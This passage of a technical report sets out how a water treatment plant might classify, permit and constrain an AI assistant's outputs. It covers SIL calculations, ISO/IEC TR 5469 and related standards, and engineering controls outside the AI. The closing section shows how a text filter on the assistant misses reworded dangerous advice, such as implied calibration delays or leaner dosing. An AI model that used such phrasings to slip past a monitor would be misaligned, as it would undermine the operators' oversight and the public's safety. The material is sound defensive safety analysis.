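Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, replies that besides ranking risks, matrices keep a workshop on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also denies that Cox condemned matrices altogether. Cox concluded that people should use them with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Talbot adds that the only consequence table in Cox's article is a poor example, so better definitions might avoid some of the problems Cox found.

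The reply about discussion is fair, but it doesn't answer the mathematical objection, because a workshop with good discussion can still rank the frost hazard last. Consequence classes have a better defence. Reversed rankings like those in the table arise because the matrix approximates probability multiplied by loss, and a consequence class doesn't try to estimate that product. Full quantification would also need a probability that the AI is wrong, which nobody can measure reliably at this plant before deployment. Consequence classes are still subject to range compression and to the vagueness of words such as "serious". The plant can reduce both problems by defining its grades with numbers wherever it has them, such as minutes of process safety time.

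A class is also a poor guide to which safety measures to buy. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that choosing measures from the top of a priority list may not reduce risk the most when their effects are correlated. Suppose the plant can afford two of three improvements. A second analyser would prevent ten units of harm, a new alarm would prevent nine of the same ten, and a fixed minimum tank level would prevent five others. Ranking by individual benefit selects the analyser and the alarm, which together would prevent ten units, whereas the analyser and the tank level would prevent 15.

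### Why a low grade shouldn't offset a high one

In a sum or an average, a good grade can make up for a bad one. That is reasonable when the qualities are substitutes, as when a flat buyer accepts a smaller kitchen for a shorter commute. The grades of an AI output aren't substitutes, because if a wrong trip limit poisons customers, they are no better off if the assistant uses no personal data or an engineer can restore the old limit in seconds.

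Adding grades is also mathematically doubtful, because grades only give an order and their definitions don't make the steps between them equal. Suppose each output has two grades on a scale from 1 to 4. Output X has 3 and 3, which add up to 6, and output Y has 4 and 1, which add up to 5, so X ranks higher. If the organisation numbered the same four grades 1, 2, 4 and 8, X would have 4 + 4 = 8 and Y would have 8 + 1 = 9, so Y would rank higher. Taking the worse of the two grades ranks Y higher under both numberings.

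Offsetting also makes a scheme easier to manipulate. A vendor who wants a lower total will improve whichever grade costs least to change, and adding documentation usually costs less than fitting a smaller pump. If the worst grade decides the class, the vendor can lower the class only by improving that grade.

The rule's drawbacks are that one overcautious grade determines the class and the organisation gets no credit for doing everything else well. Taking the worst of all four grades would also go too far. Suppose software automatically books the lorry that collects the plant's dried sludge, and the worst outcome is $20,000 in overtime. The software has the strongest possible influence because nobody checks the booking, but that doesn't make the booking dangerous. Severity therefore has to be considered first, and the other grades should matter only when there is harm to worry about.

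### A rule for the plant

The following rule is an example that the plant could adopt or change. No standards body has endorsed it. It has four classes, with 4 as the highest.

1. Severity sets the starting class: 1 for Negligible and Marginal, 2 for Critical and 3 for Catastrophic.
2. Unless severity is Negligible, the class rises by one if influence is strong or if people couldn't restore a safe state in time. Either reason is enough, and the class rises only once if both apply.
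3. If the output would count as a legally listed high-risk use by itself, its class is at least 2.
4. If the assessor can't settle a grade, the worst plausible one applies.

The rule never lowers a class below its starting point, so weak influence can't offset an unrecoverable outcome, and a long process safety time can't offset strong influence. Step 3 applies to each output separately so that one high-risk output doesn't raise the class of the others.

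The rule needs three grades of influence. Influence is weak if the output reports facts and proposes nothing. It is moderate if the output proposes something but the human check meets all the conditions for credit, including the tests with planted errors. It is strong in every other case, whether a person enters the value or software writes it.

| Output | Severity | Influence | Reversibility | Listed use | Class |
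|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shift summary | Catastrophic | Weak | Recoverable by people | Probably not | 3 |
| B: advice to postpone calibration | Catastrophic | Strong until the planner passes the tests | Unrecoverable | Arguably | 4 |
| C: dosing setpoint | Catastrophic | Strong | Recoverable by people | Probably | 4 |
| D: draft trip limit | Catastrophic | Strong | Unrecoverable | Arguably | 4 |
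| Sludge collection date | Negligible | Strong | Recoverable by people | No | 1 |

The grades for output A hold only if the plant keeps recommendations out of the summary, includes the recorded chlorine trend and sets a minimum tank level. A summary that may contain maintenance advice belongs in class 4.

Output C starts at 3 and rises to 4 because its human check doesn't yet earn any credit. If the plant added a second analyser and reduced the frequency of recommendations, and operators then caught the planted errors often enough, influence would be moderate. With a guaranteed tank level, nothing else would raise the class, so output C would drop to 3. It couldn't drop below 3, however good the operators were at catching errors.

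Output B shows a drawback of the rule. It has the best human check of the four, but it stays in class 4 even if the planner passes every test, because a drifting analyser can leave bad water undetected until it's too late to stop it. A good check makes this outcome much less likely, and the plant can consider that when it decides what the output may do, but the class still means that nobody will find out in time if the check fails.

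Three of the plant's four main outputs are in the top class, but an assistant's other outputs would be spread across more classes. Suppose it advises staff to clean the river intake screens less often, and the worst outcome is a burnt-out pump that costs $150,000. That outcome is graded Marginal, so the output starts in class 1. It then rises to class 2 because nobody has tested the human check.

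Before adopting a rule like this, the plant can test it on perhaps a dozen outputs whose order its engineers already agree on. The engineers rank the outputs from harmless to dangerous, and someone who hasn't seen the ranking applies the rule to them. Wherever the results differ, either the rule is wrong or the engineers have missed something, and they should find out which before using the rule on outputs nobody has considered.

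## What safety integrity levels can and cannot say about AI advice

The plant's four classes and the four safety integrity levels (SILs) that process engineers already use measure different things, though a manager could easily assume that class 4 means SIL 4. A SIL is the dependability required of one safety function, such as the shutdown that stops the hypochlorite pump during an overdose. The plant classifies an AI output mainly by the harm it could do. The two scales are connected because bad advice can make the plant depend on its shutdown more often, and engineers can calculate the effect.

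### Where a SIL comes from

Engineers start with two frequencies: how often a harmful event would happen without the safety function, and how often the organisation could tolerate it. The function has to close the gap:

required risk reduction = frequency without the function ÷ tolerable frequency

Suppose overdose deviations occur at the plant once in 10 years, and the plant can tolerate harm from an overdose once in 1,000 years. The shutdown then has to reduce the risk by a factor of 100, so it may fail on at most 1 demand in 100. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act, and the demand rate is the number of demands per year.

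IEC 61508 groups the permitted failure probabilities into four bands:

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

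The two middle columns apply to functions that face no more than one demand a year. The last column applies to functions that face more frequent demands or work continuously.

The plant's shutdown has a 0.005 probability of failing on demand, which is in the SIL 2 band. This figure covers the whole chain from sensor to pump. The analyser might contribute 0.003, the logic 0.0005 and the relay that stops the pump 0.0015. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 3 controller" is describing only the logic, which contributes the least. To achieve a SIL, the system must also meet IEC 61508's requirements for hardware architecture and development methods.

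### Why a SIL is not a grade of consequence

A SIL depends as much on how often a hazard arises and what other protection exists as on how severe the hazard is. Severity raises the SIL because organisations tolerate severe accidents less often and so require more risk reduction. A high SIL therefore does not necessarily mean a severe hazard, although people often read it that way.

Suppose two pressure vessels could each burst and kill one person. The owner tolerates this once in 100,000 years per vessel, and the pressure in each gets too high once in 20 years. The first vessel has no other protection, so its electronic shutdown has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which requires SIL 3. The second also has a mechanical relief valve that fails on 1 demand in 100. Its shutdown has to reduce the risk by only the remaining factor of 50, which requires SIL 1, even though the possible consequence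 is the same.

An assessor who copied the SIL of the nearest shutdown would therefore assign a much lower class to advice about the second vessel, purely because of the relief valve. This would break the rule of grading before counting the controls. Underdosing at the water plant can also kill, but no automatic function protects against it, so the assessor would have no SIL to copy.

### The calculation for the dosing setpoint

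With the shutdown as the only barrier counted, layer of protection analysis gives the same kind of product as the turbine example:

harm per year = deviations per year × probability that the shutdown fails

Without the assistant, this gives 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or harm once in 2,000 years. That is half the tolerable frequency.

If the plant adopts output C, the recommended dosing setpoint, and poor advice raises overdose deviations to 0.5 a year, harm is expected 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 times a year, or once in 400 years. That is two and a half times the tolerable frequency, even though the shutdown has not changed and would pass the same tests as before. To bring the risk back to the tolerable level, the shutdown would have to fail on no more than 0.002 of demands. Both 0.005 and 0.002 are in the SIL 2 band, so a manager who knows only that the plant has a SIL 2 shutdown can't tell whether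 it is reliable enough.

An increase to 0.5 a year is plausible. In the earlier example, the assistant gets 1 setpoint in 10,000 wrong and the operator catches nine errors in ten, which leaves about 0.35 wrong entries a year. If all of these were too high, deviations would rise to 0.45 a year. If the operator caught none, about 3.5 wrong entries a year would get through. The shutdown would then face more than one demand a year, and engineers would have to assess it by the last column of the SIL table instead of this simple product.

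The calculation can also be worked backwards to limit how often the advice can be wrong. With this shutdown, the plant can tolerate 0.001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.2 overdose deviations a year, so advice can add at most 0.1. If the operator catches nine errors in ten, at most about 1 recommendation in 35,000, or one a year, can be dangerously high. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 105,000 test cases, or three years' worth of setpoints, with no such error. The cases would also have to represent the conditions that the plant will face.

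A vendor can't avoid this work by claiming that its product almost never causes a deviation. IEC 61511 doesn't allow engineers to assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous deviations less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year, unless it was developed as a safety system. It would be odd to assume a lower rate for a language model than for the controller it advises.

All of these results assume that the shutdown fails independently of whatever caused the overdose. That isn't true of the plant as built, because one analyser serves both the operator and the shutdown. Suppose this analyser, by reading too low, causes one overdose in ten. The shutdown can't respond to those, so the result is:

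0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.005) ≈ 0.0105 per year

That is more than ten times the tolerable frequency, even without AI. The plant should give the shutdown its own analyser before relying on the calculation, and the remaining figures apply to a plant that has done so.

### What the other outputs do to the same calculation

Output D, the draft change to the trip limit, affects the probability that the shutdown fails to prevent harm. Suppose water with more than 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre is harmful, the new limit is 6 instead of 4, and one overdose in twenty settles between 5 and 6. The shutdown won't act on those overdoses, however reliable its parts are. The probability of failure becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 0.055, and harm is expected 0.0055 times a year. A technician who tests the shutdown at 7 milligrams per litre will still find that it works. The plant will also count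 slightly fewer real trips, which could look like an improvement.

Output B, the advice to postpone calibration, can also weaken the shutdown. For a simple device with hidden faults that people discover only by testing it:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden dangerous failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

With 0.01 hidden failures a year and one full test a year, this gives the original 0.005. If the technician does that test during the calibration visit, postponing the visit once by four weeks raises the figure only to about 0.0054, which hardly matters. But if the assistant recommends another four weeks thirteen times in a row, the interval between tests doubles and the figure reaches 0.01.

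| Situation | Deviations per year | Probability that the shutdown fails to prevent harm | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Poor dosing advice (C) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Test interval doubled (B) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Trip limit raised (D) | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.0055 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With all three changes, harm is expected about once in 34 years, roughly 60 times as often as before the plant had the assistant. Three different people approved the changes, and each saw only one row of the table.

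The calculation for a dose that is too low doesn't include a shutdown. If bad advice caused an underdose once in ten years, and an operator's response to an alarm reduced the risk by the usual factor of ten, underdosed water would reach customers once in 100 years.

### Why the assistant can't have a SIL of its own

Suppose the vendor tests the assistant on 10,000 cases, finds 50 wrong answers and claims that a failure probability of 0.005 makes it SIL 2. One problem is that a SIL applies to a safety function, and recommending a dose is part of normal operation. The assistant belongs in the first factor of the calculation, as a cause of deviations. The claim would still fail if the plant used the same model for a safety function, such as deciding when to stop the pump.

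The main international document on this subject is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards also published unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the procedures or another relevant factor. Relays wear out at different times, so if two relays in series each fail on 1 demand in 100 and their failures are independent, both will fail to stop a pump on about 1 demand in 10,000. Two copies of one AI model fail on the same inputs, so the second copy adds almost no protection.

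Conventional software has the same problem. IEC 61508 uses the SIL to set how strict the development methods have to be, rather than estimating a failure probability for the code. Those methods start from a specification, which for the shutdown might include the requirement "stop the pump when chlorine exceeds 4 milligrams per litre". An engineer can find the lines of code that implement the requirement and test them just below and just above the limit.

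TR 5469 explains that in a machine-learning model, the training data replaces the specification, so engineers can't trace one piece of behaviour to one requirement. Corrections are also hard to isolate. If the vendor adds flood data to improve dosing in muddy water, the new data may also change how the model behaves in a drought, so engineers can't test the flood correction separately.

Failure rates also depend on the inputs. Suppose the assistant is wrong once in 10,000 times in normal weather and once in 100 times during floods. If floods take up 2% of the year, the average error rate is about 0.0003. In a wet year with floods 10% of the time, it is about 0.0011, nearly four times as high, even though the model is unchanged. TR 5469 calls this kind of change data drift, and another of its examples is a replacement sensor with a slightly different voltage. In concept drift, the right answer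 changes while the input looks the same. This would happen at the plant if a new pipeline lengthened the water's route and the town needed a higher dose as a result.

Although existing standards are difficult to apply to the model's learned behaviour, engineers can still use them for the parts around the model. The processor and software libraries that run the model are ordinary technology, and engineers can review them in the usual way.

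### How TR 5469 sorts AI

ISO and IEC offer an example of a classification with two axes. The usage level describes what the AI has to do with a safety system. The plant examples in the last column are ours:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, where the function using AI can make decisions automatically | A model that decides when to stop the pump |
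| A2 | Part of a safety system, but unable to make such decisions | A model that checks the shutdown's analyser for faults |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | Drafting the trip limit (D) |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety system, where the resulting function can't make such decisions | Drafting the settings of a safety alarm that only alerts people |
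| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Dosing setpoint (C), postponed calibration (B) |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, thanks to segregation and control of its behaviour | Choosing the sludge collection date |

Output C closely matches level C, because ISO and IEC's example for this level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

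The technology class describes how well engineers can justify the AI's safety. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient, as may be the case for a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer chose and can explain. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the task, but engineers can identify other methods that cover the rest. In Class III, engineers can't identify enough methods to do so. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III.

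The combinations have these implications:

- **Class I at any level:** engineers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards.
- **Class II at levels A1 to C:** they also need additional requirements, which depend on the level.
- **Class III at levels A1 to C:** when ISO and IEC published the report, nobody knew a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.
- **Any class at level D:** existing concepts are enough, because the AI can't affect the safety function.

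The Class III entry is strict because it includes level C, where the AI isn't part of the safety system. A language model that writes free text is hard to place in Class II, since nobody can define the full range of its inputs or check the reasons for its answers. If it belongs in Class III, then TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods for justifying output C, even though an operator enters the number. For levels A1 to C, the same table permits only models that stop learning before use, so a vendor couldn't let the dosing assistant keep learning from the plant's data.

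TR 5469 is an informative document without mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its scope also excludes methods for AI that supplies safety information to users. An assistant that answers questions about the chlorine manual therefore falls partly outside that scope, although a wrong answer could affect the plant.

### The successor and the rules for road vehicles

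ISO and IEC are turning this work into a technical specification, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its project notice that the specification is being developed because existing general standards don't comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for terminology, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 will contain examples of application.

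The specification covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI-controlled system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. At the water plant, the conventional shutdown is in the second group and output D is in the third. Engineers are supposed to use TS 22440 together with the functional safety standard for their industry, so it won't replace IEC 61511 at a water plant.

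ISO/IEC TS 22440 isn't finished. The comment period on the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. In its announcement of a 30 June webinar, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) still called the specification a draft and warned that its content could change. If a vendor claims "compliance with TS 22440" before publication, a buyer should ask which draft the vendor means.

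The car industry is further ahead. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements ISO 26262. Its scope, as BSI reproduces it, covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies" of AI elements. An output insufficiency can occur when nothing has broken but the AI's answer isn't good enough. This category would also be useful for the water plant, because most bad setpoints would be output insufficiencies.

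In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German certification company, announced its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate, for the product development and research centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. The certificate covers management processes, so it isn't evidence that any particular model drives safely. ISO/PAS 8800 may also change, as ISO (2026) registered proposals in February for a new Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements.

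### Keeping AI out of the safety function

Many safety engineers would keep AI out of safety functions and put conventional protection around it. Existing standards mostly favour this approach. IEC 61508-3 lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, and according to TR 5469, some standards explicitly forbid AI.

The argument is that a simple device is easier to trust than a complicated one and can limit the damage when the complicated one is wrong. For example, the plant's controller could reject any setpoint above 3 milligrams per litre. If poor advice would otherwise add 0.4 overdoses a year, and the limit is credited with only the tenfold reduction that IEC 61511 allows an ordinary control system, advice adds 0.04. Harm is then expected 0.14 × 0.005 = 0.0007 times a year, which is tolerable, and the only evidence needed about the language model is a rough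 upper bound on its errors. This calculation is valid only if the fixed limit works independently of both the assistant and the shutdown.

Recent guidance generally supports this approach. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies' December 2025 guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions, and Adelard's 2026 work for the British nuclear regulator describes fixed limits and conventional monitors around AI. TR 5469 also suggests separating a risk from the AI's influence when engineers can't build a reliable test for the model. It gives less support to using people as the protective layer. In its example, a driver who doesn't know about black ice takes over from an automated car because they can't see why it is driving so carefully.

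Conventional protection also has weaknesses. A fixed limit lets through plausible errors, such as the low setpoint during the flood, and some hazards are hard to detect with a simple sensor. A light curtain can stop a robot when someone crosses a line, but it can't distinguish a person from a pallet in a busy warehouse.

### Admitting AI with new evidence

The case for AI inside safety functions rests on hazards like the one in the warehouse. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in a mailing-list post that if he had to defend using AI for safety today, people would ask why he had taken the risk (Kindermann, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). At some point, he added, he might instead have to explain why he hadn't used AI that would have prevented an accident. Engineers disagree about whether that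 point will ever come, or has already come in simpler applications.

Supporters of this approach accept that AI can't meet the old requirements unchanged, and propose different evidence. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link each safety claim to its evidence. TR 5469 gives a concrete set of questions about test data. For output C, the plant would ask:

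- whether the data includes every dangerous situation that the hazard analysis found, such as a flood or a drifting analyser
- whether it covers the reasonable variations of each, such as floods in winter and summer
- whether there are enough sufficiently different cases of each
- whether the recommended dose stays stable when the inputs change only slightly

Most recent work in this area concerns vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) presents a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge. Its first step is to decide where ISO 26262 still applies and where engineers need ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the AI system and its models. This division seems sensible because engineers can keep using decades of experience with hardware and ordinary software, and need new methods only for the learned part.

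*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how engineers derive safety requirements for AI under ISO/PAS 8800. Their sources include the system's functions, its assigned safety requirements, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses discovered in operation. This partly replaces the missing specification. At the plant, the input definition might state how muddy the river can be before the assistant has to stop recommending doses, but it wouldn't state the right dose for each permitted condition.

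For AI agents, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures such as the rate of unsafe actions, whether an agent waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. The paper presents these as evidence for a functional safety analysis, not as a safety standard. This limited claim is appropriate because an unsafe-action rate describes only the test cases. Engineers can't use it in the plant's risk calculation unless they know how often similar situations will arise and how many of the unsafe actions the operator would fail to stop.

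The choice between the two positions depends mainly on whether a conventional device can detect the hazard in time. At the plant, an ordinary sensor can measure chlorine, so there is no good reason to put a language model in the overdose shutdown. For underdosing, the plant could add a conventional trip that closes the storage tank's outlet when the chlorine is too low. The case for AI is stronger where no such sensor exists, but engineers then need evidence that the learned behaviour itself is reliable.

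Kindermann also mentions the argument that risk reduction below SIL 1 shouldn't face strict regulation. An AI monitor that reduced risk by a factor of five would fall in this range. He is wary of this argument because some developers feed data into a system and celebrate when it behaves well, without managing requirements and versions or proving that the concept is valid. The plant's figures support his caution. Without such a monitor, poor dosing advice leads to harm 0.0025 times a year. A factor of five would reduce this to 0.0005, so even a modest claimed reduction can determine whether the risk appears tolerable.

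## Turning a class into a permission

The plant's engineers have put the dosing setpoint (output C) in class 4, but the night-shift operator needs to know whether they may enter the number on the screen. That depends on the output type's permission, which defines what outputs of that type may do, from appearing on a display to changing a setpoint. Someone has to grant the permission before the system goes live, and the plant's equipment should make it hard to exceed.

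### The approval step

Approval at the plant could follow five steps:

1. Staff list every output type in a register.
2. An assessor gives each one a class.
3. The project team collects the evidence that the class requires.
4. The person entitled to approve that class grants a permission, with conditions if necessary.
5. Anything missing from the register has no permission.

A register entry records the output type, its context of use, the four grades and the reasons for them, the class, the evidence, the permission and the approver's name. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, recommend an inventory of AI components and of the other components that rely on them. This is a useful start, but it would list the plant's assistant only once, and the register needs an entry for each of the assistant's outputs. An inventory can also miss AI built into other equipment.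 The agencies report that vendors increasingly build AI into industrial devices, and they advise owners to require details in the contract and to keep control over switching these features on and off. At the plant, a dosing feature that came with a new pump controller would stay off until it had a register entry.

"No permission" is harder to apply to text than to a pump controller, because people can't unread text. For text, it means that nobody may use the output as the reason for changing something at the plant or skipping a planned job, and no software may pass it on to equipment. Anyone who finds an unlisted output useful can ask for it to be classified. The default matters because assessors will forget some outputs. If the plant allowed everything it hadn't listed, each forgotten output could become an unexamined hazard. Under the default, anyone who wants to use a forgotten output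 has to wait for it to be classified.

The approver needs authority over everything the output can affect. For example, the maintenance manager shouldn't be the only person to approve output B, because postponing the chlorine analyser's calibration weakens the overdose shutdown, which is the process safety engineer's responsibility. The approver also shouldn't be the manager whose project is running late.

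### What each class permits

The classes ignore safeguards such as the shutdown, so the permission is where the plant gets credit for them. Each class has a starting permission and a wider one that the plant can earn with evidence. There are four kinds of permission:

- **Display:** people may read the output but may not change anything because of it alone.
- **Propose:** a person may act on the output after a specified check.
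- **Prepare:** software fills in the change, and a person releases it.
- **Act:** software makes the change itself, within fixed limits.

The table is an example for the plant, not a published standard.

| Class | Starting permission | Widest permission | Evidence for the widest permission | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act | Act | The worst outcome in writing and a short trial | Manager of the work affected |
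| 2 | Display | Prepare | Tests on past cases, covering wrong, missing and late outputs | Operations manager |
| 3 | Display | Propose | As for class 2, plus independent evidence for the person checking and enough catches in tests with planted errors | Operations manager and process safety engineer |
| 4 | None | Propose | As for class 3, plus protection that works without the AI or the person, a calculation showing that the remaining risk is tolerable, and a review from outside the project | Site director, with the safety engineer's written consent |

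Applied to the plant, this gives:

| Output | Class | Permission when the system goes live | Possible later permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shift summary | 3 | Display | Display |
| B: advice to postpone calibration | 4 | None | Propose one postponement of up to four weeks |
| C: dosing setpoint | 4 | None | Propose a dose every two hours |
| D: draft trip limit | 4 | None | Propose a limit within the engineering change procedure |
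| Sludge collection date | 1 | Act | Act |

The plant's managers may be disappointed that their new assistant can at first only summarise the shift and book a lorry, but each of its other outputs can qualify for a permission.

Output D is probably the cheapest to approve, because the checks need more staff time than new equipment. An engineer would calculate a trip limit from the design file before opening the assistant's draft, and a second engineer would review both. Independently of both engineers, the shutdown could reject any limit above 5 milligrams per litre, the level at which we assumed the water becomes harmful.

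For output B, the shutdown would first need its own analyser. The maintenance software should also refuse a second postponement in a row. In the earlier calculation, one four-week delay hardly affected the shutdown's reliability, but thirteen in a row doubled its probability of failure.

Output C needs the most work. The plant could start by recording the recommended doses without showing them to operators. Engineers would then compare them with the doses that operators chose and with the hand samples. A year of this would produce 35,040 recommendations, a third of the roughly 105,000 error-free cases required by the earlier risk calculation. This comparison wouldn't show whether operators can catch a bad dose, so the plant would still need tests with planted errors, preferably in a simulator. The plant would also need a second analyser, a guaranteed tank level and an automatic trip for low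 chlorine. Even then, the permission should go no further than "propose", because the agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

### How Canada scales its requirements

Canada's federal government already uses the four impact levels described earlier to scale its requirements for administrative decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also cover systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the assessment by keeping a person in the process.

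In the table, the peer review column follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the other columns follow the 2023 text of the directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat:

| Level | Peer review | Human involvement | Training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None | None |
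| II | At least one expert | As for Level I | Documentation on the system | None |
| III | At least one expert | A person must make the final decision | Documentation and courses | Deputy head (the department's top official) |
| IV | At least two experts and two independent reports | As for Level III | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

In November 2024, the Government of Canada proposed filling most of the gaps at Levels I and II. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme would approve Level I and II systems, and staff would carry out quality assurance and could override the system's decisions. Departments would also record overrides at every level. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring among the improvements.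 Departments must follow the amended wording, which may differ from both earlier texts.

The peer review process starts with a step worth copying. Reviewers check the answers that produced the impact level, and if they find discrepancies that could require a new assessment, they stop until the department has resolved them. It makes sense to do this first because the level determines all the other requirements. A reviewer at the plant who started with the test results might spend weeks checking evidence for class 2 before noticing that the output belongs in class 4.

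Canada requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. This rule assigns responsibility, but an officer can satisfy it by accepting everything the software recommends. Override records help a little, but a low override rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it, and only planted errors can show which. The plant's table therefore requires evidence that the check works, not just that someone performs it.

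### Enforcing the permission outside the AI

A permission that exists only in a register depends on everyone remembering it. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe several engineering measures that work even when people forget or the AI does something it shouldn't. Their guidance is voluntary, and control engineers already know most of the measures.

The agencies prefer networks that push data out to the AI without giving it lasting inbound access. At the plant, a server inside the control network would send a copy of the chlorine, flow and temperature readings to a second server outside, where the assistant would read them. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction. With a diode in place, neither the assistant nor a hacker who takes it over can write a setpoint. This rules out "prepare" and "act" for anything in the control system. An operator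 could still read a bad number from the assistant and type it in.

Limits on values can stop some of those entries. The agencies recommend safe operating bounds for the equipment, and the plant's controller could already reject any dose below 1.5 or above 3.0 milligrams per litre. A limit on the total change would add protection against slow drift. In the earlier example, the assistant lowered the dose by 0.02 every fifteen minutes, and the operator accepted each step. If the controller required a second person's approval to lower the dose by a total of more than 0.3 per shift, it would accept 15 of these steps and block the 16th, after about four hours, with the dose at 1.7. The plant could restrict increases only by the fixed upper limit, because the operator may need to raise the dose quickly during a flood.

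If output C earns its permission, the plant also needs to decide when to withdraw it temporarily. The agencies recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. Software outside the assistant could remove the recommendations from the screen under any of these conditions:

- The river is muddier than in any of the test cases.
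- A sensor that the assistant relies on has stopped reporting.
- The recommended dose differs from a conventional estimate by more than 0.5 milligrams per litre three times in a row.

The screen would then show a table of doses by flow and temperature, like a printed one, and the operator would choose from it. Unfortunately, the assistant is most likely to be unavailable during a flood, when choosing a dose is hardest. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment manually, so operators need regular practice at dosing by hand, including in simulated floods.

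The remaining measure is human approval before a control change. For AI that only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest using a site's existing change management process. They urge more caution when AI influences control directly, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Approval should take place in the control system, with a login that the assistant doesn't have. The approver should see the old value, the new value and a reading from an independent instrument. The approval should lapse if the proposed value changes afterwards.

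### When free text can contain any class of advice

These measures are simplest to apply to an output with a fixed form, such as a dose shown in a box on a screen. They are harder to apply when staff can also ask the assistant anything. For example, an operator might ask why the hypochlorite pump is noisy, and the answer might end by suggesting that the pump could run more slowly overnight, which would lower the dose.

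The plant could put the whole chat function in class 4, based on the worst advice it might give. This follows the classification rule, but then nobody could use the chat function even to find a page in a manual. The plant could instead use a filter, which is software that reads each answer and blocks anything relevant to safety.

Assume that the assistant produces 10,000 outputs a month, that 50 are safety-relevant, and that the filter catches 95% of those:

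missed outputs = 50 × (1 − 0.95) = 2.5 a month

A filter that catches 95% of the 50 outputs it should stop each month will miss about 30 a year. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in a given month is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. To let through only one a year, the filter would have to catch 599 out of 600. Not every missed output is wrong, and people will ignore some of the wrong ones, but the plant can't control which ones.

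False alarms are a drawback of a stricter filter. If the filter blocks 2% of the 9,950 harmless outputs, it stops 199 of them, along with 47.5 that are relevant to safety. About four out of five blocked outputs are then harmless, and the staff who review them will soon expect the next one to be harmless. The agencies advise owners to compare an AI system's false positives with how often true positives occur.

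The plant would also struggle to find out whether the filter catches 95%. If someone read 200 random outputs that the filter had let through each month, they would find a missed one in only about one month out of 20. Planted test messages would be more informative, but only for the kinds of wording the tester thinks of. "Postpone the analyser calibration" is easy to recognise, but "the analyser should be fine until the new year" gives the same advice without mentioning maintenance, and "most plants run a little leaner in winter" could lead an operator to lower the dose.

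A filter on wording can therefore reduce the amount of dangerous advice, but the plant can't rely on it to prevent dangerous actions. There are far fewer ways to change the dose than ways to suggest changing it. The plant should enforce its most important rules at those points:

| What could happen | Where the plant can prevent it |
|---|---|
| The dose changes | The controller limits both the value and the total change |
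| Nobody calibrates the analyser | The maintenance software keeps the job due until an authorised person moves it |
| The trip limit rises | The shutdown rejects any limit above a fixed ceiling and requires two logins |
| Someone opens a drain valve by hand | A lock on the valve, with a written permit to get the key |

The plant's barriers then apply to the 2.5 missed outputs just as they would to a bad idea from a colleague or a manual, and no one has to identify the source.

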